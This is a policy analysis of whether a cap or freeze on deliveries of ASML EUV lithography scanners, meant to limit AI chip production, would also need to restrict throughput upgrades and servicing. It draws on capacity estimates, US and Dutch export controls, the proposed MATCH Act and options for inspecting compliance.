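Suppose an agreement stopped all deliveries of new low-NA scanners at the end of 2026 but allowed upgrades. For every 100 3800Es upgraded from 220 to 230 wph, chipmakers would gain 1,000 wph, equivalent to 4.3 new scanners rated at 230 wph. For every 100 3600Ds upgraded from 160 to 185 wph, they would gain 2,500 wph, equivalent to 10.9 new scanners. ASML has demonstrated 185 wph on a 3600D but has not announced an upgrade with that rating, so the second example is hypothetical.

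The next table applies these gains to the estimated fleet, along with the largest published upgrade packages for the 3400B and 3400C. It counts only 71 of the 101 3800Es because the other 30 arrived with the faster configuration.

| Upgrade | Scanners | Gain per scanner (wph) | Total gain (wph) | Equivalent new scanners (230 wph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3800E, 220 to 230 wph | 71 | 10 | 710 | 3.1 |
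| 3600D, 160 to 185 wph (hypothetical) | 176 | 25 | 4,400 | 19.1 |
| 3400C, 135 to 160 wph | 60 | 25 | 1,500 | 6.5 |
| 3400B, 112 to 137 wph | 45 | 25 | 1,125 | 4.9 |
| All four | 352 | – | 7,735 | 33.6 |

The low case includes only the 3800E upgrade. It assumes that owners of 3400s have already installed the available packages and that the 3600D gets no upgrade. The gain is 710 wph, or about 1% of the fleet's rated throughput. This is 5% of the capacity ASML is adding through deliveries in 2026, or less than three weeks of deliveries.

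The high case includes all four upgrades and assumes that none of these scanners has received them yet. In this case, the upgrades add about 7,700 wph, or 12% of the fleet's throughput. That is 56% of the capacity delivered in 2026, or about seven months of deliveries.

Over half of the gain in the high case comes from the hypothetical 3600D upgrade. Without it, the gain would be about 3,300 wph, equal to the capacity of 14 or 15 new scanners. If the upgrade added only 7 wph per scanner, a percentage gain similar to that of the latest 3800E upgrade, the 3600Ds would together gain about 1,200 wph instead of 4,400. The result therefore depends more on the size of this upgrade than on any of the guesses about yearly shipments. How the older scanners are divided between models hardly matters, because each is assumed to gain 25 wph.

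The high case probably overstates how much capacity upgrades can still add to the 3400s, because many owners have presumably bought the packages already. If all of them have, the high case falls to about 5,100 wph, equivalent to 22 new scanners.

#### A check against upgrade sales

Upgrade revenue suggests that the low case is too low. The earlier estimate of €20–27 million for a 25 wph upgrade works out at roughly €1 million per wph. At that price, upgrading all 71 of the 3800Es would bring in about €0.7 billion, far less than the roughly €3.4 billion that ASML probably earned from upgrades in 2026. DUV upgrades could account for much of the difference, but some of the revenue probably came from 3400s and 3600Ds, since Fouquet said that ASML had upgrades for every version of its low-NA scanners.

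The price per wph is uncertain, and ASML might charge less for speed on an older machine than on a new one. But Dassen said on the July call that prices of new systems had historically risen closely in line with throughput, while customers got improvements such as better overlay for free. If upgrades are priced the same way, the high case would cost chipmakers roughly €6–8 billion.

Some of the upgrades that ASML sold in 2026 will be running by the end of the year. Chipmakers could therefore add less capacity during a freeze, but the fleet would start the freeze with more than the 64,000 wph estimated above.

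#### How quickly chipmakers could get the gain

Under a freeze, the gain would arrive gradually. In 2025, ASML upgraded most of the slower 3800Es, probably a few dozen machines, in about six months. At 60 scanners a year, upgrading all 352 in the table would take almost six years. But the work would probably take less time, because software upgrades should be much faster and ASML could reassign engineers who would otherwise be installing new scanners.

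#### How upgrades compare with the deliveries they would replace

The comparison with new scanners uses rated throughput and assumes that fabs use both equally. An upgraded 3400 or 3600D would still have looser overlay than a new 3800E, so it could not replace one on every layer. But it would need no extra floor space, and its throughput gain might exceed the rated gain on high-dose layers.

An upgrade adds capacity only once, while deliveries add more every year. If ASML meets its plan for 2027, it will deliver about 20,000 wph of new capacity that year. For 2028 it has been investigating a further 30% increase, to about 110 scanners, which would add another 28,600 wph if all of them were 3800Fs. A freeze covering both years would therefore withhold about 48,500 wph, and the upgrades in the table would offset between 1% and 16% of that. The percentage would be lower if ASML expands further,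 which Fouquet said in October it would have to do to meet demand.

New upgrades could raise these figures. ASML plans to release more in 2027 and 2028, and a freeze would give it a strong reason to develop them faster. For example, upgrading all 101 3800Es from 230 wph to the 3800F's 260 wph would add about 3,000 wph, as much as 13 new scanners, though ASML has not announced such an upgrade. Adding this to the high case would bring the total to about 10,800 wph, or 22% of the capacity withheld over the two years.

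## The record of export controls on parts, software and servicing

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the help that Americans may give to advanced chip fabs in China, including work on machines already installed there. The Netherlands followed in 2023 with controls on some older lithography machines. The MATCH Act, now before the US Congress, would go much further. China has never received a commercial EUV scanner, so the record comes from older DUV machines.

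### What counts as an upgrade in export law

An upgrade can involve new parts, software, technical knowledge and engineers' labour, and export rules treat these separately. The table shows how the rules apply to an advanced Chinese-owned fab.

| | Dutch and EU rules | US rules | MATCH Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Licence if specially designed for a listed machine | Licence if the part is under US jurisdiction | Licence, normally denied |
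| Software | Licence if specially designed for a listed machine | Licence if under US jurisdiction, including software keys | Licence, normally denied |
| Technical knowledge | Licence if required to make or use a listed machine | Licence if under US jurisdiction | Licence, normally denied |
| Engineers' labour | Licence only for certain military and weapons uses | Licence for US persons, with an exemption that covers ASML's engineers | Licence, normally denied |
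| Repair separated from improvement? | Only in exemptions | Only in exemptions and licensing policy | No |

### US limits since October 2022

The US Commerce Department's October 2022 rule controls the activities of "US persons" as well as goods. US persons are American citizens, permanent residents, American companies, and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to service equipment in a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, including repairing or upgrading it, even if the equipment contains nothing American.

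ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop supporting customers in China while it worked out which fabs the rule covered. The Wall Street Journal reported that two American equipment makers, KLA and Lam Research, were withdrawing engineers stationed at the Chinese memory maker YMTC. ASML expected a smaller effect on its own business and could still send engineers who were not US persons.

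The restriction remains in the regulations, but in October 2023 Commerce exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands. An American engineer at ASML can therefore service a Dutch machine in China without a licence for the labour, although the parts and software may still need one.

Other US provisions cover those parts and software. Anything under US jurisdiction needs a licence if it is going to an advanced fab in China. A foreign-made part usually comes under US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or if certain American technology went into making it. In December 2024, Commerce extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan.

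The December 2024 rule also clarified that a software key, which unlocks a program or a function of a machine, needs the same licence as the software or hardware it unlocks. This approach lets a government control a software-led field upgrade even when no part crosses a border.

### The Dutch rules

In 2019, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to China lapse. EUV scanners were already on the European Union's list of dual-use goods (civilian products with possible military uses). In September 2023, the Netherlands added its own controls on ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water. It extended these controls to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, in September 2024.

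The Dutch list also covers software specially designed for the use of these machines and the technology required for their use. In EU export law, "use" includes installation, maintenance, repair and overhaul. ASML may therefore need a licence to send a software update or a repair manual, even if it doesn't make the machine faster. The controls expanded to more machines in 2024, and to the software and technology for those machines.

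The EU rules on servicing labour are much looser. They define technical assistance to include repair and maintenance, but generally require a licence only when the work is connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. An engineer who travels to an ordinary commercial fab without carrying controlled parts, software or documents may not need a licence.

The EU's sanctions on Russia prohibit technical assistance and other services related to the maintenance and use of dual-use goods. European law can therefore restrict engineers' work directly, although in this case it does so as part of sanctions on a hostile country.

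Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government planned not to renew some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China. That business continued despite any refusals. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a US ban on selling and servicing machines in China would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The Dutch controls remain in place, and the Dutch government is resisting the American proposal to tighten them.

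### Where the rules separate repair from improvement

The clearest distinction between servicing and upgrading is in a US licence exception for servicing and replacement parts. It defines servicing as inspection, testing, calibration or repair, and excludes work that improves a product's accuracy, capability, performance or productivity. Even the smallest throughput upgrade would be excluded. The Commerce Department does not allow exporters to use the exception for the most advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China, so the distinction has little practical effect for that equipment.

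The EU's dual-use list makes a similar distinction by exempting the minimum software and technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods whose export a government has already authorised. An upgrade that makes a machine faster than it was at delivery seems to go beyond that minimum. It is less clear whether the exemption applies to the machines that the Dutch national list adds.

The closest precedent for allowing maintenance but not upgrades concerns foreign-owned fabs in China. In August 2025, the US Commerce Department withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, bring American equipment into their Chinese fabs. The department said it intended to license what they needed to keep operating, but not to let them expand capacity or upgrade technology. Reuters later reported that both companies had received approval for 2026. A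 government can therefore try to separate maintenance from upgrades for companies it does not regard as adversaries, but this case does not show how well officials can tell a better replacement part from an ordinary one.

Under a rule attached to American chip subsidies, companies that accept the money agree not to expand advanced production in China by more than 5% for ten years. But the rule counts an increase only if it comes from a new clean room, production line or other added space, so the extra capacity from making existing machines 10% faster would not count. Like a delivery cap, the rule limits capacity at willing companies and leaves much the same gap for upgrades.

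### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict servicing. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 and in the Senate on 13 April. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the servicing restriction the critical part of the bill's effort to align allied controls with American ones. The article also points out that a future administration could not undo the law's controls on its own.

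#### The original text

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced, defines servicing to include repair, calibration, installation, refurbishing, software and firmware updates, training, process adjustments and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) uses the same definition. The definition does not distinguish between restoring a machine's performance and improving it, so a phone call about a fault would fall under the same rule as a new light source.

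Both versions of the bill would require a licence for servicing at covered Chinese facilities and direct officials to deny it. According to a summary from the office of the sponsor, Representative Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, the covered facilities include every fab run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. The bills would also impose countrywide restrictions on equipment that China cannot produce at comparable quality and in sufficient quantity. Existing fabs owned by companies from outside the countries of concern would be exempt from at least the export restrictions.

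The countrywide restrictions would cover all immersion DUV machines, and the House text specifies that they apply regardless of overlay. Under the earlier Dutch and US controls, overlay determined which of these machines needed a licence, so a buyer could import a machine that fell just outside the controls and improve it later. Covering every machine would prevent such imports, and the servicing rule would stop the maker from helping with later improvements.

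The bills also cover components, which closes a possible way around a ban on complete machines. But the agencies would first have to determine which components, other than those already listed in the text, met the bills' conditions.

Under the original text, the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, which could be extended once by 90 days. If they did not, the US government would have to apply its own controls to their equipment. It could claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine that contained controlled American content, or restrict the use of essential American components. ASML would find these controls hard to avoid because its light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego.

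#### What the committee changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a replacement text that the sponsor offered in committee, loosens the bill's restrictions on servicing. Work at important Chinese fabs would still require a licence, but officials would no longer have to deny it. Exports to those fabs would face a presumption of denial, meaning officials would normally refuse them. The deadline for allies rises from 150 to 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension.

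One clause leaves some doubt about the change. The government would have to certify that it reviews applications for servicing "under the same standard", and the preceding clause sets a presumption of denial for exports. The phrase might mean the standard used for exports, or one standard shared by the United States and allied countries. On the second reading, officials could approve repairs and refuse upgrades, though the licensing provisions contain no test for telling the two apart.

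The replacement text also lists DUV light sources, optics and lasers among the components that agencies should consider controlling. A government that controlled the equivalent EUV parts could limit many hardware upgrades without judging each engineer's work, but it would also have to license ordinary replacement parts.

#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. In June, the sponsor proposed it again as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the softer approach to servicing. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, cited sources who expected the Senate's defence bill to include the act too. American Compass, a conservative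 policy group, has published a letter urging congressional leaders to keep it in the final version.

The MATCH Act was still a proposal in early December 2026. The News International's *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH ACT chip export controls with Trump* (2026) reported on 27 November that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit. A week later, Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

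The Dutch government objects mainly to the US making the rules for ASML's exports. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's Dassen argued instead that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster. An agreement that the Netherlands had joined would avoid the Dutch objection, but ASML's would remain if a cap gave customers or rival governments a stronger reason to develop an alternative supplier.

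### What happened when suppliers withdrew

In October 2018, the United States cut off the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua from American suppliers. The Financial Times reported in January 2019 that the company would stop production that March. This is evidence that a fab can fail quickly without outside support, but it is weak evidence of how an established fab would fare. Jinhua was only starting production, it lost materials and equipment as well as service, and its Taiwanese partner, UMC, also suspended their joint work.

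YMTC fared differently. It lost American support in October 2022, yet the MATCH Act's sponsors still considered it one of China's important advanced chipmakers in 2026. An operating fab can apparently keep running after some suppliers leave, at least if it has trained staff, spare parts and other vendors. The case is weaker evidence about lithography, because the suppliers reported to have left mainly made other equipment.

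SMIC's case is even harder to interpret. It produced the 7 nm-class processor that Huawei put in a phone in 2023, despite US restrictions on its suppliers. But SMIC printed the chip with DUV machines, and ASML could still service many such machines in China. The case therefore shows that a chipmaker can produce 7 nm-class chips with older scanners, but it doesn't show that those scanners can run for years without ASML.

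Supporters of the MATCH Act expect a complete withdrawal to be much more damaging. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that DUV machines need constant service from the companies that build them, and that ending it could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. This forecast suggests a slow decline rather than an immediate stop, which would give Chinese companies time to find parts and train engineers.

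#### Upgrades without ASML

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had improved older ASML Twinscan NXT DUV machines with parts from the secondary market. The fabs wanted the machines for advanced chips, including AI processors, and reportedly used independent engineers for some of the work.

The report matters because it covers upgrades as well as repairs. If it is right, controls on ASML's own work did not stop customers from upgrading delivered machines. But the press coverage omits figures needed to estimate the added capacity, such as the number of machines and their output before and after the work. A better wafer stage might also have improved overlay more than speed.

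Such upgrades are easier for DUV scanners than they would be for EUV. ASML has sold immersion DUV machines to many customers for about two decades, so used machines and parts are available, and many engineers know how to work on them. Only a few companies own EUV scanners, and they still need nearly all of their machines. A buyer of used EUV parts would have far fewer places to look, and ASML would probably notice if a complete stage or light source went missing.

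Former employees could still take some knowledge elsewhere. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with components from older ASML equipment. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. This suggests that experienced people with government backing can reproduce parts of the technology, but that a productive scanner requires much more than a working light source.

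### How long an EUV scanner could run without ASML

ASML's customers rely on it for spare parts, diagnostics and engineers who work at or near their fabs. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that EUV scanners need such frequent upkeep that they would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. It also reported that some customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service arrangements. Losing ASML's engineers would therefore hurt some fabs less than losing its parts.

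The consumable parts give a rough idea of the timing. A scanner with a 2019 droplet generator and no spare would probably stop within about a month of continuous operation. With six spares and staff who could install them, it might run for half a year. A current scanner would likely run longer in both cases, because newer generators probably last longer.

The collector would cause a slower decline. Suppose it loses 10% of its remaining reflectivity every 46 days, based on Chen's 2021 figure, and the fab cannot clean or replace it. By the earlier formula, an NXE:3400C that starts at 135 wph at 30 mJ/cm² would slow as follows:

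| Continuous operation without a new collector | Throughput (wph) |
|---|---|
| Start | 135 |
| 3 months | 118 |
| 6 months | 102 |
| 12 months | 75 |

The decline would be faster on high-dose layers and slower with a recent, longer-lasting collector. Another fault, such as a failed laser component or vacuum pump, might stop the scanner while its collector was still in good condition.

These figures suggest that most scanners would lose substantial output within months if parts and service stopped completely. A fab with a large stock of spares could delay this. It could also take parts from some scanners to keep the best ones running for a time, but this would reduce the number in operation. The estimate is uncertain because no EUV customer is publicly known to have tried to run a fleet this way.

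#### Remote shutdown

Bloomberg also reported that ASML could disable EUV scanners at TSMC remotely if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources and did not explain how the shutdown would work. It might use a dedicated command or depend on ordinary service access.

A remote shutdown would be useful in an invasion but is a crude way to control capacity. The ability to shut down a scanner remotely does not mean that ASML could prevent a customer from changing its speed, or that a government could verify the speed from outside. Remote control might stop working if a fab disconnected the scanner from ASML's network, although the disconnection could be a warning sign.

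### How far the precedents apply to EUV

EUV scanners also depend on their maker, probably even more heavily, because no competitor could supply a complete set of parts. Governments have already licensed parts, software and knowledge separately, and US rules already distinguish servicing equipment from improving its performance.

The export controls on China are meant to deny advanced production to particular companies, so a machine that gradually fails serves their purpose, whereas a cap on new deliveries would leave existing fabs in operation. If the cap came with a ban on all servicing, as in the original MATCH Act, output could fall far below its starting level. The maintenance-only policy for Samsung and SK Hynix in China is closer to what a cap would need.

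A cap would also restrict different customers. Chinese fabs have strong reasons to evade foreign controls, and some of China's adversaries want those fabs to fail. The customers under a cap would include TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron, which want faster scanners but also need good relations with ASML and their own governments. They might comply more readily than the Chinese companies have, and they could allow inspections. They would also have more political influence with the governments enforcing the cap, and could press for exemptions.

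Existing export thresholds would need to change because they are not based on throughput, the number of wafers a scanner processes per hour. The DUV rules use features such as wavelength, resolution and overlay. An upgrade could raise throughput without changing any of these, so the scanner would stay in the same legal category. The Senate's MATCH bill mentions throughput, but only as one factor in judging whether Chinese equipment is comparable to the market leader's.

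Dutch licensing would also apply to some customers more easily than others. ASML needs licences to export controlled EUV equipment to Taiwan and South Korea, where many of the scanners are. A general EU authorisation removes the need for individual licences in most cases for exports to the United States and Japan. Intel's fab in Ireland is inside the EU, so an upgrade sent there from the Netherlands would not normally count as an export.

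## Whether a cap on deliveries would have to cover upgrades and service

Several published proposals would limit AI chip production by controlling chipmaking equipment, but they don't specify what should happen to scanners that chipmakers already own. Limiting deliveries is probably enough to slow the growth of capacity, but an agreement to freeze capacity would also have to limit upgrades that raise throughput. Neither goal requires an end to ordinary maintenance.

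### What published proposals cover

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, parties could not transfer AI chip manufacturing equipment, even to one another, without the consensus of an Executive Council that would start with two members, the United States and China. The Council would consider whether the recipient might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Transfers of AI chips between parties would normally go ahead. The draft is stricter about equipment because a fab can produce chips for many years, while an AI chip typically lasts only a few. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the parties make each year.

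The draft's articles on definitions and chip production do not mention upgrades, spare parts or servicing. Its definition of manufacturing equipment includes lithography but leaves the full list to an annex. If the annex listed components, a more powerful laser would need the Council's approval. A software setting that speeds up a scanner the fab already owns might not count as a transfer of equipment.

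*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international register that would cover key optics and lasers as well as complete EUV scanners. Suppliers would have to declare transfers, and inspectors would audit suppliers and fabs. The paper also proposes production quotas for AI chips. The closest it comes to covering servicing is to list denial of vendor support as a way to pressure violators, which is a penalty rather than a limit on capacity.

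*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only two of them include export controls on fab equipment, and the same two are the only ones that include caps on chip production. The comparison has no category for upgrades or maintenance, but it groups similar measures together, so it could omit a brief mention of either in one of the proposals.

Other proposals limit who may have the technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would keep the most advanced AI chips from states that do not accept international safeguards. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, discusses a Dutch newspaper article in which Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten call for ASML to sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that meet democratic and safety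 standards. Van Gerven shares their concern about AI but argues that only international agreements can contain it. Under either the Secure Chips Agreement or Maheshwari and Barten's plan, an approved chipmaker could presumably add as much capacity as it liked.

An agreement could also limit the number of AI chips directly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests inspecting fabs to check that they stay below a maximum number of chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs that matter for AI chips at fewer than 20. If inspectors could count the AI chips leaving every fab, upgrades would not affect compliance with the limit. They would still affect how fast a country could increase production after leaving the agreement, the danger that Scher and colleagues want their production limit to reduce.

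A cap on scanners limits AI chip output less precisely than a chip quota does. EUV scanners also print phone processors, so a chipmaker could produce more AI chips by making fewer phone chips, without upgrading any scanners. The cap makes most sense as a backup to a quota, or as a substitute where chipmakers will not let inspectors count their chips.

None of these proposals includes a worked-out rule for upgrades, so the four options below come from an analysis of how the scanners work and what ASML sells.

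### What the cap is for

If ASML carries out its delivery plan for 2027 and the expansion it is studying for 2028, low-NA capacity will grow by about 76% in those two years. If deliveries stopped and upgrades continued, the packages counted earlier would raise capacity by 1% to 12%. A government that only wants to slow the growth of AI chip production could reasonably accept that smaller increase.

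A freeze is different, because a 12% increase would defeat its purpose, and upgrades developed during the freeze could add more.

To reduce capacity, an agreement would have to take scanners out of use or let them wear out. A cap on deliveries would do neither, even combined with a ban on upgrades.

### Limiting deliveries only

Complete scanners are easy to count. ASML plans to ship about 85 low-NA machines in 2027, each weighing about 180 tonnes and travelling on several aircraft. A cap on complete scanners alone could be enforced without access to customers' fabs, and it would leave chipmakers free to maintain and improve the machines they have.

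If the cap allows some deliveries, it should limit their combined throughput rather than the number of machines. In July 2025, ASML expected its advanced customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity than in 2024, with about the same number of new systems, because the NXE:3800E is faster than the model before it.

The bigger problem is that ASML could start to sell something close to a new scanner as an upgrade. It has converted one DUV model into another before. When it introduced the NXT:1980Di, which improved overlay and productivity, ASML (2015) announced that a field upgrade could bring every NXT:1970Ci to the new model's performance. No conversion of this kind is documented for NXE scanners, and it would be much harder for a 3600D. But if new machines were unavailable, customers might pay for a new source, new stages and new optics in an old frame.

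The agreement could prevent this by counting large modules as deliveries. A US licence exception for repairs makes a similar distinction, covering subassemblies such as circuit boards but not major subsystems. The remaining upgrades would be limited by the older hardware, which is probably good enough for a cap meant to slow growth.

### Banning upgrades that raise throughput

A freeze on deliveries combined with a ban on settings and parts that make installed scanners faster would come much closer to holding capacity constant than a freeze alone. ASML supplies the software and most of the specialised parts, so the ban would mainly have to apply to ASML. Chipmakers would keep the capacity they have already paid for.

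Chipmakers could still raise output by changing their own processes. Printing a layer at 20 instead of 30 mJ/cm² on an NXE:3400C raises output by 26%, more than any published upgrade for that model does.

However, chipmakers already have strong reasons to make such changes where they can, and the ban would remove one source of growth without making the others any easier. But a chipmaker that could not buy extra scanner speed would probably spend more on better resists. An exact freeze would also require a limit on the number of wafers or chips.

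The ban would also be expensive for ASML, which probably earned billions of euros from upgrades in 2026. The company and its customers would therefore press for a narrow definition of an upgrade. Many ordinary repairs also make a scanner slightly faster.

### Counting upgrades against the cap

An agreement could instead set a yearly allowance in wafers per hour (wph) and let chipmakers choose how to use it. An allowance of 5,000 wph, a little over a third of what ASML is delivering in 2026, would cover 21 new NXE:3800Es at 230 wph each. If chipmakers first upgraded the 71 older 3800Es from 220 to 230 wph, they could still buy 18 new machines.

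This treats a wafer per hour the same whether it comes from a new scanner or an old one, so ASML gains nothing by presenting a delivery as an upgrade. Setting the allowance to zero would freeze total capacity, but a chipmaker could still upgrade eleven 3800Es by 10 wph each if it scrapped one NXE:3400B rated at 112 wph.

However, such trades could raise actual output if the scrapped scanner had been idle. In 2022, about a third of the scanners exposed half of all the wafers. The agreement could prevent such increases in output by basing the credit for a retired scanner on the wafers it exposed in the previous year.

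How much of the allowance an upgrade uses also depends on the dose at which ASML measures throughput. On the earlier estimates, 20% more source power makes an NXE:3400C 11% faster at 30 mJ/cm² but 16% faster at 80 mJ/cm². The agreement could require tests at both doses and count the larger percentage against the allowance. The upgrade would then use about 21 wph of the allowance instead of 15. No single number can represent every layer a fab prints, but testing at two doses would remove much of the advantage of choosing upgrades that show only modest gains in the official test.

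### Restricting service contracts

Restricting service would be the most powerful of the four options. EUV scanners depend on ASML for parts and expertise, so most would lose substantial output within months if ASML stopped all service. Regulators would not have to distinguish repairs from improvements, because both would stop.

Cutting off spare parts would go well beyond freezing capacity. On the earlier estimate, six months of continuous operation without a new collector would slow an NXE:3400C by 24%, which is more than any published upgrade for that model adds. The decline would also be hard to predict, because a fab with a large stock of spares could keep running after others had to stop.

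A service ban would affect every chip made on the scanners. Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes that produce AI chips also produce smartphone chips. Memory makers use EUV scanners too, so a shortage could spread to computers and phones. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a similar risk for China's main memory makers, which depend on ASML's DUV machines. According to CSIS, an abrupt end to deliveries or servicing would degrade their production, and memory prices had already risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

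Supporters of a reduction might accept these drawbacks, but shutting down some scanners would reduce capacity more predictably. Turning off 40 NXE:3600Ds, for example, would remove 6,400 wph, or 10% of the estimated low-NA capacity at the end of 2026, and the other scanners would keep running normally. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes something similar for whole fabs, with satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm the shutdown.

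The agreement could also let ASML repair and service scanners as much as before, but require its service contracts to forbid faster settings and give inspectors access to the work reports. The servicing licences in the revised MATCH Act are similar. Withdrawing service could still be a penalty for a chipmaker that broke the rules.

### Repairs that also improve the scanner

A freeze that allows maintenance has to address work that both repairs and improves a scanner. The US licence exception for repairs, which excludes improvements, is a useful starting point. Under *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* (eCFR), each replacement part must take the place of one existing part, which the owner must destroy or return. Exporters may not use the exception to stockpile spares abroad.

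The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, *How to use License Exception RPL*, is more lenient about improvements. It was written for equipment such as pumps and valves, and gives the example of a part that raises a pump's flow from 20 to 22 cubic metres per hour. That part counts as a replacement if 22 is within the range of the original design, but a part that raises the flow to 60 does not. The guidance measures improvement by the criteria in the export control list, which for scanners do not include throughput, so a cap that used this test would have to add throughput to the criteria.

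#### A more reflective collector

Replacing a worn collector with a better one resembles the pump example. ASML used a better collector to reach 185 wph on an NXE:3600D, which is 16% above the model's specification but only 4% above the 178 wph ASML had already reached. Under the guidance's test, the answer would depend on how ASML defined the original design range. Small improvements could also add up, since two successive 10% gains make a scanner 21% faster.

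A better solution is to allow the new collector mirror and turn down the laser, so that the fab can make the repair without raising the scanner's top speed. If the new mirror reflects 20% more light, the source can produce the same EUV power with about 17% less laser power.

Average output might still rise a little. An NXE:3400C with an ordinary collector slows from 135 to 126 wph as it loses 10% of its light. With a better collector, the fab could gradually turn the laser back up and keep the scanner at 135 wph, exposing about 3% more wafers over the same period. Trying to prevent such a small gain would probably not be worth the effort.

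#### Software that fixes faults and adds speed

ASML could bundle a faster setting with a fix that a fab needs. The agreement could require ASML to put speed increases behind a separate software key, so that the fab could install the fix without them. This should be possible for a change in laser power or stage acceleration. It would be harder if the fix saved time, for instance by removing an unnecessary delay between two moves. ASML would then have to add a delay elsewhere or ask for an exemption.

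Fewer faults also mean more working hours. If availability rose from 85% to 93%, a scanner would expose about 9% more wafers a day at the same hourly speed, twice the percentage gain from the 3800E's latest upgrade. A freeze on wafers per hour should allow this, even though daily output would grow, because it would be perverse to make ASML leave faults in place.

#### A better version of a discontinued part

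ASML will not make every part for older scanners indefinitely. If the only available replacement for a part is better than the original, a strict ban on improvements would eventually make the scanner impossible to repair, as a ban on service would do sooner.

The agreement could permit the new part if ASML adjusts the scanner to its previous speed and confirms that it no longer supplies an equivalent of the old part. The owner would have to return or destroy the old part, as under the US exception. Otherwise a fab could replace working parts early and use the old ones to keep other scanners running.

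#### Better overlay at the same speed

An overlay upgrade may yield more usable chips from the same number of wafers. For example, if it raised the share of usable chips on each wafer from 80% to 84%, the fab would get 5% more usable chips. The upgrade might also let an older scanner take over demanding layers from a newer one.

Banning overlay upgrades because they improve yield would be hard to justify under a cap on throughput. Yield also improves when chipmakers adjust their own processes or buy better measuring equipment, so a consistent ban would have to cover a large part of their engineering work. It seems more practical to allow overlay upgrades and require ASML to sell them separately from speed upgrades. ASML planned a separate overlay package for the NXE:3400B, so selling them separately is possible in at least some cases.

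### Fixing each scanner's speed at a recorded baseline

Most of these cases become easier if the rule applies to the whole scanner instead of each part. At the start of the freeze, an inspectorate would record the speed of every scanner by serial number. ASML could then install any part or software as long as the scanner did not exceed its recorded speed. The rule would allow the better collector, the software fix, the substitute part and the overlay upgrade.

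The best compromise for a baseline might be ASML's original acceptance results, updated for upgrades installed before negotiations began. Using the model's published specification would be a mistake, because an owner whose 3600D ran at 178 wph would have to slow it by 10% to meet the specification of 160, while owners of slower machines could speed them up to the limit. Measured speeds are fairer, but owners would have a reason to tune their scanners just before the test.

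The baseline also needs measurements at more than one dose. Suppose ASML gave an NXE:3400C 50% more source power and programmed enough extra waiting time to keep it at 135 wph at 30 mJ/cm². The scanner would pass a test at that dose, but at 80 mJ/cm² it would run at 80 wph instead of 67, a gain of 20%. Testing at both doses would reveal the change and let inspectors estimate exposure time and overhead separately, as the earlier calculations did for the 3400C.

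Some tolerance is unavoidable because no two test runs are identical. But if every owner used all of a 3% tolerance, the estimated fleet would gain about 1,900 wafers per hour, equal to 8 new scanners. The inspectorate could reduce this gain by allowing 3% for any one machine but requiring each chipmaker's average to stay within 1%.

With these changes, the baseline looks workable for a freeze. It would not stop growth in output from lower doses, better availability or fuller use of idle scanners. It also requires regular access to fabs, which a cap on deliveries does not.

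### How inspectors could check compliance

Controls at the point of sale do not show what happens afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that export controls in general assume someone can verify how the buyer uses the equipment but provide no way to do so. For upgrades, the most useful evidence would come from ASML's business records and the scanners themselves.

ASML presumably knows what it has sold to each customer, but its public figures are too general for inspectors to rely on. For example, it does not disclose delivery dates for the systems in its order backlog, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Inspectors would need its order book and the configuration of each scanner to compare each upgrade order with the machine's baseline.

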